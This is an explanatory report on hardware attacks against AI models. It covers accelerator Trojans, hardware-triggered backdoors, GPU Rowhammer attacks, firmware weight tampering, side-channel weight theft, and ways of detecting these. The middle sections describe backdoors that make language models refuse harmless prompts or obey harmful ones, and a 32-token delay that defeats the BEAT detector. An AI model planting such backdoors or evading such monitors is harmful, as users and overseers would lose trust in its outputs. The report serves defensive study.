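FINN's check compares the generated circuit with the original model on a single input and then resets the circuit, so the count never reached five. Ahmed and colleagues clearly saw the accuracy loss when they ran batches of 1,000 pictures on the board, and any customer who did the same would have seen it too. They note that an attacker could choose a larger number. If that number were a billion, a camera processing 30 frames a second would take more than a year to reach it, and few buyers test a product for that long before accepting it.

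### A tampered model on an unaltered chip

A model can also behave differently on two chips when nobody has tampered with either. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can vary slightly with the order of the additions, and different processors add in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

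Differences this small almost never change a model's answer, because one category usually scores well ahead of the others. Möller and colleagues adjusted a model's weights until two categories were nearly tied for a chosen picture. They then made further small changes until differences in rounding made the model choose one category on one processor and the other category on another. The attacker must tamper with the model and know which processors the victim uses, but doesn't need physical access to a chip.

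Researchers tested the attack on ImageNet with three kinds of vision model and five Nvidia configurations. It succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of configurations. The exception was one model on an A100 and a partitioned version of the same A100, where the calculations were identical to the last bit and left no difference to exploit. The tampered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. A harder version of the attack, in which the model had to fail on one processor and work on all the others, succeeded in 64% to 99% of cases.

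The method has narrower uses than a hardware Trojan. It works on pictures chosen in advance, and it became less successful as the researchers added more of them and was no longer effective with five. They tested large processors for data centres and workstations, so the results do not show how well it would work on the chips in phones or drones. The backdoors are also easy to remove, since one step of retraining on clean data left at most 6% of them working.

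Even so, the attack complicates the investigation of a failure. If the original camera frame gets a different answer on another processor, the cause may be an altered model rather than a bad chip in the device. An investigator would also need to run the frame on a second processor of the same type, from an unrelated source, and check how close the scores were.

### How far the evidence goes

The five Trojan studies show that a small change to an accelerator can control a model's answers, but they provide much less evidence about how easily anyone could get such a change into a product. The two studies with results from physical boards, by Warnecke and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, used FPGAs, which a researcher can easily reconfigure. To put the same circuit into an ASIC, an attacker would have to get it through a company's design checks or fit it into a finished layout at the foundry.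 Warnecke and colleagues argue that their attack would carry over to ASICs because some have a similar structure, but they did not make one.

The success rates are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Warnecke and colleagues found that the model misread 78% of patched stop signs. Ahmed and colleagues mainly reported the loss of accuracy over all pictures. Clements and Lao counted single chosen images. A higher percentage in one study therefore does not mean that its attack is more dangerous.

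Most of the image triggers were also digital. Amgain and colleagues pasted a three-by-three-pixel square into the image file. The square covers less than 0.02% of a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture. To work in the physical world, a marking of that size would have to be photographed at the right distance and angle, then survive focusing, compression and resizing. The larger patch on the traffic signs is more plausible as a physical sticker, though it would also have to work in rain and at dusk.

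Claims that a Trojan would escape detection need the most caution. The researchers ran many software defences, and those results are solid for the models they tested. Their case that hardware inspection would miss a Trojan rests mostly on argument. A circuit that occupies 0.1% of an accelerator may well be undetectable among the normal differences between chips, but none of these five studies tested this by measuring a batch of manufactured chips.

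A supplier who can edit a model's weights can plant an ordinary backdoor without altering the chip, so altering the chip is worthwhile only when the buyer scans models carefully enough to find ordinary backdoors. At present, that is probably more true of a few defence and security customers than of the makers of household cameras. Amgain and colleagues ran an ordinary backdoor attack for comparison. It made the two small language models refuse harmless requests in 95% and 97% of cases, and on one of the other tasks it beat their own method.

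### Why separate checks can both pass

Suppose a careful buyer has one laboratory examine the model on a trusted computer and another test the chip. The table shows what each laboratory would be dealing with.

| Study | Has someone changed the weights in the model file? | Does the model misbehave on a trusted computer? | Has someone changed the circuits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clements and Lao | No | No | Yes |
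| Warnecke and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Amgain and colleagues (images) | Yes, slightly | No | Yes |
| Amgain and colleagues (language) | Yes, slightly | No | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Möller and colleagues | Yes, slightly | Only if it has the targeted processor | No |

Even if the first laboratory made no mistakes, it could report that the model in any of the five Trojan attacks behaved correctly. The second laboratory would be very unlikely to activate the Trojan in a HAMLOCK chip with a standard set of chip tests or a different model, because the Trojan responds to values that one particular edited model produces. The buyer would then have two accurate, favourable reports about a device that fails when the model and chip run together.

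A buyer who trained the model could expose the edits in the HAMLOCK attacks by comparing the weights in the finished device with the originals. Amgain and colleagues consider this practically impossible once the model is inside the hardware, because the weights may be fixed on the chip or encrypted. A buyer could make the comparison possible by insisting on a way to read the weights back. The comparison would not detect the attack of Warnecke and colleagues, which leaves the stored weights unchanged.

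The alternative is to test the model and device together. Warnecke and colleagues suggest giving the same inputs to the device and to a copy of the model running in ordinary software, then comparing the results. How well this works depends on when the Trojan interferes. Their Trojan replaces weights every time the target model runs, whether or not the patch is present, so the scores for ordinary pictures should often be slightly off. A tester would have a better chance of noticing this by comparing scores than by comparing only final answers, since overall accuracy barely changed. The accelerator's 8-bit arithmetic also helps, because its results should match those of a correct software copy exactly.

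HAMLOCK would be harder to catch this way because its circuit does not change the scores until the trigger appears. In the experiments, accuracy on clean pictures was the same with and without the altered hardware. Two detectors that examined the complete system through its inputs and outputs did little better than chance.

The language-model version was less clean. With the trigger that the model writes itself, Qwen2.5-3B refused 10.4% of ordinary requests on unaltered hardware and 17.4% on the altered chip. A tester who sent 100 ordinary prompts to each could expect about seven extra refusals from the altered chip. On Llama-2-7B the difference was about one in 100, which would be easy to overlook.

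One existing test of the complete system, BEAT, did catch an attack. It looks for replies that depart from a model's usual refusals. When the altered chip made a model comply with harmful requests from the first token, BEAT flagged 93% of the triggered prompts on Llama-2-7B and 97% on Qwen2.5-3B, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When Amgain and colleagues delayed the change by 32 tokens, so that each reply began with a normal refusal, the detection rate fell to between 5% and 12%, and examining more of the reply did not restore it.

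The tester also has to choose what to compare the device with. A different type of processor is unlikely to contain the same Trojan, but if the model uses floating-point arithmetic, its scores will differ slightly because the two processors round differently. The tester must tolerate these small differences, and the effect of a backdoor like the one Möller and colleagues built is small enough to fall within that tolerance. A second chip of the same type avoids most of the rounding problem, but it will also contain the Trojan if the attacker altered the design or the masks. Comparing the device with both is safer than using either alone.

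Testing the combination is therefore necessary, but it cannot rule out these attacks because nobody can try every input. Buyers can make the attacks harder by controlling who handles the weights and who handles the accelerator. The HAMLOCK attacks require a supplier, or a group of suppliers working together, to edit the weights and alter the accelerator. A device maker can prevent the first of these changes if it prepares its own weights and can confirm that the chip company has not changed them. This is not always practical, since chip companies usually provide the software that converts a customer's model for their hardware, as Ambarella does.

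The device maker is normally the first company to have both the final model and the final chip, so it is the natural one to run the test. It would have to repeat the test after each model update, because nobody would have checked the new model on the old chip.

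## How memory, firmware and physical access expose a model

A device can pass a test of its model and chip together and still go wrong later, because a sound accelerator computes with whatever weights reach it. In a smart camera, the storage, the memory and the firmware that moves the weights between them may all come from different suppliers. Anyone who can change the weights at any of these points can alter the model, and anyone who can read them can copy it.

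### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

Working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and must be refreshed many times a second. If a program opens one row of memory cells thousands of times between refreshes, the neighbouring rows lose charge faster and some of their bits may flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to access.

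Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found eight bits they could flip and placed a model's weights in those memory locations. Flipping one bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

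The reason is the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that give a number e, and ten fraction bits that give a number m. Its value is normally

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024)

The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.0625 when one of its bits flips.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
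| Original weight | 0 | 01011 | 0000000000 | 0.0625 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01011 | 0000000001 | about 0.06256 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11011 | 0000000000 | 4,096 |

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to e, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Most weights in a typical network are smaller than 2, so this bit is normally 0. If a neuron multiplies the weight by an input of 3, the product should be about 0.19, but after the flip it is 12,288, far larger than the other terms in the neuron's sum. Later layers then spread the error to all the scores.

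Lin and colleagues' experiment matched this arithmetic. They tried four of their bit flips on five image classifiers. The two that hit the highest exponent bit reduced every classifier's accuracy to chance, while the two that hit fraction bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each of which damaged a different weight, though eight attempts were usually enough. All 50 took about half an hour per model.

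The attack required the attacker's program to share the card with the victim's, and the card's error correction was off. None of the flips fell on the equivalent bit of a 32-bit weight. Many embedded accelerators use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so a single flip does far less damage. The attacker also could not choose the model's answers, and testing the model on a few pictures would reveal that its answers were no better than chance.

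### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

Nvidia confirmed the problem and, in July 2025, urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory system repair any single flipped bit in a small block of data. It takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the card by 3% to 10%. Some GPUs do not offer ECC, according to Tom's Hardware.

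In a follow-up attack described in *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. Their program could then read and write all of the card's memory. They copied a language model's weights and then took control of the whole computer. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. This left the weights untouched, so checking only the weights would not have revealed the change.

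GPUBreach also worked only with ECC off, which was the default at two cloud companies that rented out such cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later defeated ECC itself. It produced about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the original attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block. Nvidia's ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it can treat three as one and change the wrong bit.

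The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider. On that card they caused about one crash an hour. They also gained full control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

GPUThor did not work on the newer GDDR6 cards the group tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs generally use HBM. Another team tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware.

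Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, passed on the recommendation to combine ECC with an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which parts of the main memory a graphics card can reach. OSG warned that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update would not fully fix the problem. An IOMMU helps, but Lin and colleagues got past one with a triple flip. They found only one such flip on the A6000 with ECC on, so this route is much harder than the others.

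### Changing a model from the computer around it

An attacker who already controls the computer can rewrite a model's weights directly. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with Nvidia, demonstrated how this could affect a running model. The scenario assumes the attacker has compromised a part of the system beneath the model. Eclypsium's list of such parts, quoted in Geller (2026), *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

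According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report, researchers changed two of a model's answers by remotely altering its weights. One change raised the model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. The other made it advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users don't notice it. The model still appears to work afterward, whereas some Rowhammer attacks reduce a model to guessing.

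Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium's own account, says traditional security controls did not detect the compromise. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, explain how this can happen. Most tools monitor the main processor, but an attacker can change the weights in the GPU's memory. A check of the model file would still pass, as with the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built. Stojaczyk and Tinoco, who work for a company that sells GPU monitoring, carried out a similar attack in their laboratory and detected it by tracing each GPU task back to the code that had issued it.

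Eclypsium also has a commercial interest, since it sells firmware and hardware checks. But two independent hardware-security experts endorsed its findings, according to 何, and Nvidia did not deny that the attack was possible. A spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and said strong controls on memory access would effectively block them. The demonstration shows what an intruder could do after getting in, which Nvidia's reply suggests would be hard.

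Eclypsium has described a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in the controller that administrators use to manage Nvidia's DGX servers remotely. An attacker without a password could have used the flaw to plant a lasting backdoor in the firmware and control every model the server ran.

Lyngaas (2026) reported the Eclypsium work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. An attacker who changes weights remotely does not need a tampered chip, though the headline could suggest one. Replacing the graphics card would not help if the malicious firmware were elsewhere in the server.

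### What carries over to phones, cameras and drones

The Eclypsium scenario also applies to cameras and drones, which have firmware, an operating system and drivers beneath the model. Whoever controls these layers can alter the weights after the device has checked the model file. Small devices may be easier targets, since Areno found that much firmware runs without an integrity check and few cameras have security software that watches the accelerator. An attacker would still need a way in, such as a stolen update key, an unpatched flaw or a few minutes of physical access.

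The evidence on bit flips is less direct, because the Toronto group did not try to ruin a model on a phone or one of Nvidia's Jetson modules. Those devices use a low-power memory called LPDDR instead of the GDDR6 on the group's cards, but LPDDR has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues note that earlier tests flipped bits in one generation of LPDDR after opening a row about 4,800 times. The A6000 needed at least 12,300. Lin and colleagues also cite an attack that used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in the phone's memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson among the products for which Nvidia recommended ECC.

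The attacker also has to run a program on the device, which on a phone could be a malicious app. A drone usually runs only software that its maker or operator installed, and an attacker who could add a program would probably have simpler ways to sabotage the drone.

### Stealing the weights from a device in hand

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy it from storage. The software on the drone computer that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so reading it took no special measurements. If the maker has encrypted the file, a thief can try to learn about the model by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions while the model runs.

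Emissions can reveal a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered these details from the magnetic field around a GPU. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) did similar work on a Jetson Nano with an oscilloscope and a commercial probe that scanned the chip for the best position. The researchers made the task easier by slowing the GPU to 76 MHz and having the board signal when the model was about to start. A thief who could not run software on a locked device would have neither advantage.

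An enemy who learns a model's architecture can train a similar network and use it to look for camouflage or decoys that may also fool the original. The architecture alone does not provide a working copy, because it leaves out what the model learned.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) reported that small Jetson-type GPUs leak the weights themselves. In attacks of this kind, the attacker typically gives the model known inputs, guesses a weight, predicts how the emissions should vary and keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. Recovering a few weights this way shows that the chip leaks, but copying a whole model takes much longer. At one weight a second, a model with 25 million weights would take more than nine months. An attacker could speed this up by working on many weights at once, but mistakes in the early layers would affect everything after them.

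Most of these measurements require a probe very close to the chip, and often an opened case. That is a serious obstacle to attacking a device in someone's home, but a minor one for an army with a captured drone and a laboratory. *Kraken* (2026) examines attacks from farther away as well as close up. If the more distant attacks become practical, keeping strangers from opening the device will offer less protection.

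Physical access also allows voltage glitching, in which someone briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to make it skip or fail a check. Amir (November 2026) reported in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that a glitch had made 80 gigabytes of memory available on a card that Nvidia had deliberately limited. The glitch removed a feature restriction and exposed no keys or weights, but some devices use similar checks to protect secrets.

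### Encryption, secure storage and tamper response

A maker can keep the weights encrypted in storage and memory, so that someone who copies either gets unreadable data. Nvidia offers this on servers, where encrypted models load directly into encrypted memory. The server receives the decryption key only after attestation, a signed report on its hardware and software. Nvidia says this check typically happens once, at start-up, so it would not detect later changes to the weights. Encryption also slows processing, so in one protected mode for eight GPUs working together, Nvidia leaves the links between them unencrypted.

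Encryption hides weights but does not stop bits from flipping. In many designs, one flipped bit in the encrypted data scrambles a whole 16-byte block when the chip decrypts it, which would ruin eight 16-bit weights instead of one. A separate integrity check could detect the damage. Lin and colleagues list such checks among possible defences, along with memory that counts how often programs open each row. They say nobody has measured the overhead of these defences on GPUs.

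A drone flying through jamming cannot fetch the key that decrypts its model's weights from a server, so it has to carry the key on board. Secure storage keeps the key in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. This protects well against someone who removes the memory chips, but less well against someone who takes over software allowed to use the key. The key may also leak through a side channel, or the factory technician who loaded it may have kept a copy. Even with perfect secure storage, the accelerator has to use the decrypted weights, and its emissions can then reveal them. Designers can disguise the signal by mixing random numbers into the arithmetic, but this slows the computation and requires more circuitry.

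Tamper response is meant to destroy the key that decrypts the model before a thief can use it. When sensors detect an opened case, an odd voltage or an extreme temperature, a circuit erases the key. The circuit needs power, so a crash that cuts off a drone's battery may disable it. A designer can avoid this by keeping the key in memory that loses its contents without power, but somebody then has to reload the key before each flight. If the sensors are too sensitive, a hard landing or a very cold day may also trigger erasure, leaving the owner unable to run the model.

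## What testing and inspection can establish about a chip

Secure storage, tamper sensors and integrity checks are circuits too, and they protect a model only if they match what their designers intended. Engineers have five main ways to check this. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues surveyed the methods then available and concluded that none could detect every type of Trojan.

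| Method | What the tester needs | What it can find | What it misses | Destroys the chip? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional tests | A working chip and the right answers | Trojans that the test inputs activate | Rare triggers; leaks that leave the answers alone | No | Test time |
| Analysis of design files | The design code or a list of its gates | Suspicious circuits in the design | Unfamiliar Trojans; anything a foundry adds later | No | Expert time |
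| Side-channel comparison | A chip known to be unaltered | Extra circuits that change power use, timing or emissions | Very small circuits | No | Measuring equipment and a trustworthy reference |
| Imaging | Sample chips, the layout file and an electron microscope | Differences between the silicon and the layout | Trojans already in the layout; parts that look alike | Yes | Days of laboratory time per chip |
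| Monitoring in use | A second processor or a software check | Wrong answers as they occur | Leaks; faults that both processors share | No | Extra hardware and power in every device |

### Functional tests and the sampling problem

A functional test checks whether a chip gives the right output for a given input. Factories test every chip, but mainly for manufacturing defects. Engineers generate those tests from the original, Trojan-free design, and Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) warn in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that the tests may be less effective at finding Trojans.

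Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction p of all inputs and the tester tries N of them at random. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the probability p that a test exposes a flaw is one in ten million, 10,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance takes roughly 3/p tests, or 30 million. A device maker could run that many, since a camera processing 30 frames a second would get through them in less than 12 days, and a dozen cameras would need about a day.

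The attacker chooses p, the probability that a random input triggers the Trojan. *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a Trojan that researchers planted for a demonstration, which was triggered by three particular bytes. Three random bytes match about once in 17 million tries. A real chip fed 100 million random bytes a second would have a 95% chance of meeting that trigger within about half a second. If the attacker made the circuit slightly larger, so that the trigger was eight bytes long, reaching the same 95% chance would take about 17,500 years.

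Random bytes could contain any possible trigger, but test photographs are limited to what was in front of the camera. If the trigger is a sticker that exists only in the attacker's workshop, a million photographs of ordinary street scenes cannot contain it.

An attacker who knows the tests in advance can also design an alteration that passes them. Many chips test themselves when they start up. A built-in circuit feeds in a fixed series of patterns, compresses the results into a short signature, typically 32 bits, and compares it with the expected one. Dubrova and colleagues describe an earlier attack that altered a few transistors in a random number generator, so that each output depended on 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128. The attacker simulates different alterations until one produces the expected signature, which takes about two billion attempts on average. The weakened generator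 then passes both its self-test and the standard tests for randomness. One remedy is to wait until after manufacture to load a secret key that determines the test patterns, so that the foundry can't prepare for them.

A trained model's ordinary errors can also hide malicious ones. Suppose an image classifier is right 95% of the time, a Trojan makes one additional answer in ten million wrong, and a tester who knows the normal error rate exactly counts the mistakes. To have a 95% chance of detecting the Trojan, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester would need more than 50 trillion images, because with fewer the chance variation in ordinary errors hides the extra ones. Comparing every answer with that of a trusted copy of the model reduces the number to about 30 million, since a single mismatch is then suspicious.

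### Testing a processor without its design files

Someone who buys an off-the-shelf processor gets a manual but no design files, and usually has no unaltered chip for comparison. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to choose better tests for such a buyer. They reasoned that attackers like to build triggers from rare events, and that events that are rare in one processor will often be rare in another that uses the same instruction set. They therefore started from an open-source processor with the same instruction set as the target.

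The team ran ordinary benchmark programs on the open design and noted which internal signals were rarely active. A script traced each signal back to the instructions that affect it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then described the event associated with the signal, such as a misaligned memory access, and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed to compile or didn't cause the event, the model received the error report and tried again.

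They then ran the programs on two other open-source processors, treating their designs as secret. Marocchino uses the same instructions but organises its work differently. The programs triggered 253 (83%) of its 304 events below the study's rarity limit of 5%. On PicoRV32, which uses a different but similar instruction set, they triggered 86 of 101 such events, though the converted test programs had added only about two percentage points to the coverage.

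These figures measure how many events were triggered, which is a weaker result than detecting Trojans. Hasan and colleagues simulated both processors and could watch the internal signals, whereas a real buyer would see only the chip's output and would have to notice that it was wrong. An event that happens 5% of the time is also far more common than a one-in-ten-million trigger. When the team combined several rare events into one trigger, coverage fell to about 60% in the part of Marocchino that fetches instructions. They did not test an AI accelerator, and a maker of proprietary accelerators may have published nothing similar enough to start from.

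### Searching the design files

A buyer with access to the design can look for a Trojan before manufacturing begins. The two main forms of design file are code that describes what the circuit should do and a netlist, which lists the logic gates and connections that software produces from that code. Trojans are harder to spot in a netlist because the software rearranges and merges gates.

A 2025 contest run by Cadence, a chip-design software company, asked teams to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists. The final test had 40 infected designs and 20 clean ones. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, 2026) compared the five best entries with two methods of their own. One, called LoRD, is a set of hand-written rules. The other is a small BERT-type neural network, a kind of language model, which they trained on the contest's 30 practice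 designs.

The contest judged how well each method picked out the Trojan's gates. Precision, P, is the share of flagged gates that really belong to the Trojan, and recall, R, is the share of the Trojan's gates that the method flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean designs judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 95% |
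| Top five teams | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.886 | 70% |
| BERT model | 0.204 | 0.831 | 0.254 | Not tested |

The rules checked all 60 designs in under a minute. But Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote them from the published descriptions of the same ten Trojans. One rule looks for a particular gate that feeds exactly two others, and several depend on the netlist keeping the names of groups of wires. An attacker who read the rules could probably avoid them. The contest's Trojans leaked keys, forced resets or changed ordinary logic, and none was designed to change a model's answers.

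The poor BERT score is weak evidence about what larger models could do, since this one had only about 25 million weights and few examples to learn from. The 70% accuracy on clean designs is more worrying, because a company that checked 200 clean circuit blocks at that rate would get 60 false alarms. Even the rules would produce about ten. Both rates are rough because the test included only 20 clean designs.

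Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, got much better results from a language model, this time on design code. Their system scored an F1 of 0.99 for deciding whether a block contained a Trojan and up to 0.93 for locating the suspicious lines. However, about 80% of the blocks were infected, so a program that flagged every block would score 0.89. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write the Trojans, so the system may have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's coding style, which a human attacker wouldn't share.

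Real Trojans are presumably far rarer. If one block in 10,000 had a Trojan, a detector that caught 99% of Trojans and wrongly flagged 1% of clean blocks would raise about 100 false alarms for every Trojan it found. It could still help an engineer decide which blocks to read first.

Formal verification software uses logic to prove what a circuit can or cannot do. It considers all possible inputs together, so it can detect even rare triggers. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that runs simulations and formal checks on design code. In a test on an encryption circuit with a planted Trojan, the one triggered by three bytes, the assistant found unexpected memory elements, reproduced the leak of the key in simulation and proved that the leak was possible.

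Random testing could not guarantee a result this good, but the result comes from one Trojan that the same team had planted. The paper's figure of 87.73% measures how faithfully the assistant's written answers follow its sources, not the share of Trojans it finds. The type of proof it uses also covers a limited number of clock cycles. A Trojan that counts a billion pictures before acting, like the larger version of the one Ahmed and colleagues built, would be far beyond any practical limit. Someone also has to specify what must never happen, which is easy for a rule like "the key never reaches the status light" but harder for "the model never misreads a stop sign", because that has no exact definition that software could check.

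Another gap is in securing chips assembled from several companies' chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon joined in one package. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, found no language-model tools made for this purpose. It also describes an AI system that rearranged netlists to evade software for detecting stolen designs, and succeeded in 90% of cases. Trojan detectors may be no harder to evade.

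### Comparing a chip with a golden chip

A Trojan added at the foundry won't be in the design files, but its circuits use power and can slow nearby signals. A tester can measure a chip's power use, timing or radio emissions without damaging it, and compare them with those of a golden chip, one known to be unaltered.

Small Trojans are hard to detect because no two chips are identical, and a small Trojan's effects get lost in the normal variation. In 2015 Dubrova and colleagues estimated that the smallest detectable Trojan is between 1,000 and 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. By that estimate, the weight-swapping Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, at 0.24% of its accelerator, should be detectable. The HAMLOCK circuits, at 0.1% or less, are around the limit, and the Trojan in the toy language-model accelerator is far too small to detect. These comparisons consider only size,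 and a Trojan that does almost nothing until it is triggered may be harder to detect than its size suggests.

Golden chips are also hard to get. One method is to measure a sample chip thoroughly, take it apart to confirm that it matches its design, and then use the measurements as the reference for the rest of the batch. This works if an attacker altered only some of the chips. If the attacker altered the masks, the sample has the Trojan too. It will then fail inspection or, if the inspection misses the change, its measurements will be a bad reference.

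Designers can add circuits that make tampering easier to measure, such as small oscillators whose frequency shifts when someone changes the logic around them. But Dubrova and colleagues note that a dishonest foundry could alter those circuits as well.

### Photographing the silicon

Imaging is the most direct check on a foundry because it shows what the factory made. The best public test is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres, and assumed that an attacker could act only at the foundry or in transit.

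For each of the four chips, the Red Team made ten small changes to the layout files and left the silicon alone. This produces the same mismatch between layout and silicon as tampering at the factory. Four of the ten changes made it look as though someone had added a working standard cell in an empty space, and the other six as though someone had swapped one cell for another. The Blue Team had to find these 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

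To see the cells, the Blue Team milled open each package, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed what remained with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined thousands of images, lined them up with the layout and cut out an image of every cell. It then searched the supposedly empty spaces for vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and compared each working cell with a reference image of its type.

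| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

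The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. There were also 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris, so only about one alarm in 15 was real. That is tolerable, since a person can look through all 554 pictures in a day. Microscope time is a bigger obstacle. The area photographed on the 28-nanometre chip was slightly under one square millimetre, and at the same speed, a processor of 100 square millimetres would take about five months to photograph.

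According to innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, thought machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed, and that working in a clean room would also help. In March 2026, a group that included Becker used the same images to test whether better pictures would be enough. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* averages 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compares the positions of the vias. If two types have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, their similarity is 0.75. A similarity of 1 means this method cannot tell them apart.

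The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs of cells with a similarity of 1 but different functions. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, though some pairs came close. In most of these pairs, one cell does the opposite of the other. On the 28-nanometre chip, for example, some buffers, which pass on a bit unchanged, had the same pattern of vias as inverters, which flip it.

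On the original 2023 challenge, the new method found all 24 swapped cells. It reduced false alarms for swaps from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it produced more than 5,000 because it mistook bright specks for vias. The perfect detection score is partly luck, since the Red Team picked its swaps at random and happened not to use any of the identical pairs.

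An attacker would choose the swaps more carefully. The researchers replaced two inverters with buffers in the 28-nanometre layout of a small open-source processor, which then treated every program as having the highest level of access. They did not manufacture this chip. An ordinary test would expose the change as soon as a program tried something forbidden. To avoid this, a Trojan would need a rare trigger, which would take more swaps.

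More expensive imaging can distinguish some of these pairs. One approach is to image the contact layer, where differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon can show up. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that good images of this layer cost 16 times as much as those of a metal layer. X-ray imaging could in principle work without destroying the chip, but it has so far required a particle accelerator to reach this level of detail.

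Designers can instead avoid the look-alike cells. Leaving out the nine cell types in the five identical pairs made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from every cell in the design. Removing every opening for an attacker is harder. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

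Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can image only a sample of each delivery. If an attacker changed the masks, every chip made from them carries the change, and one good inspection could be enough to find it. If only 1% of the chips in a delivery are altered, ten random samples have less than a 10% chance of including an altered one, and inspectors would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance.

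### Watching for wrong answers in use

A buyer who can't rule out a Trojan in advance can try to limit what it does. The traditional method in aircraft and other critical systems is to run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote. If the processors come from different designers and foundries, one Trojan cannot change the result. With only two processors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which processor is at fault.

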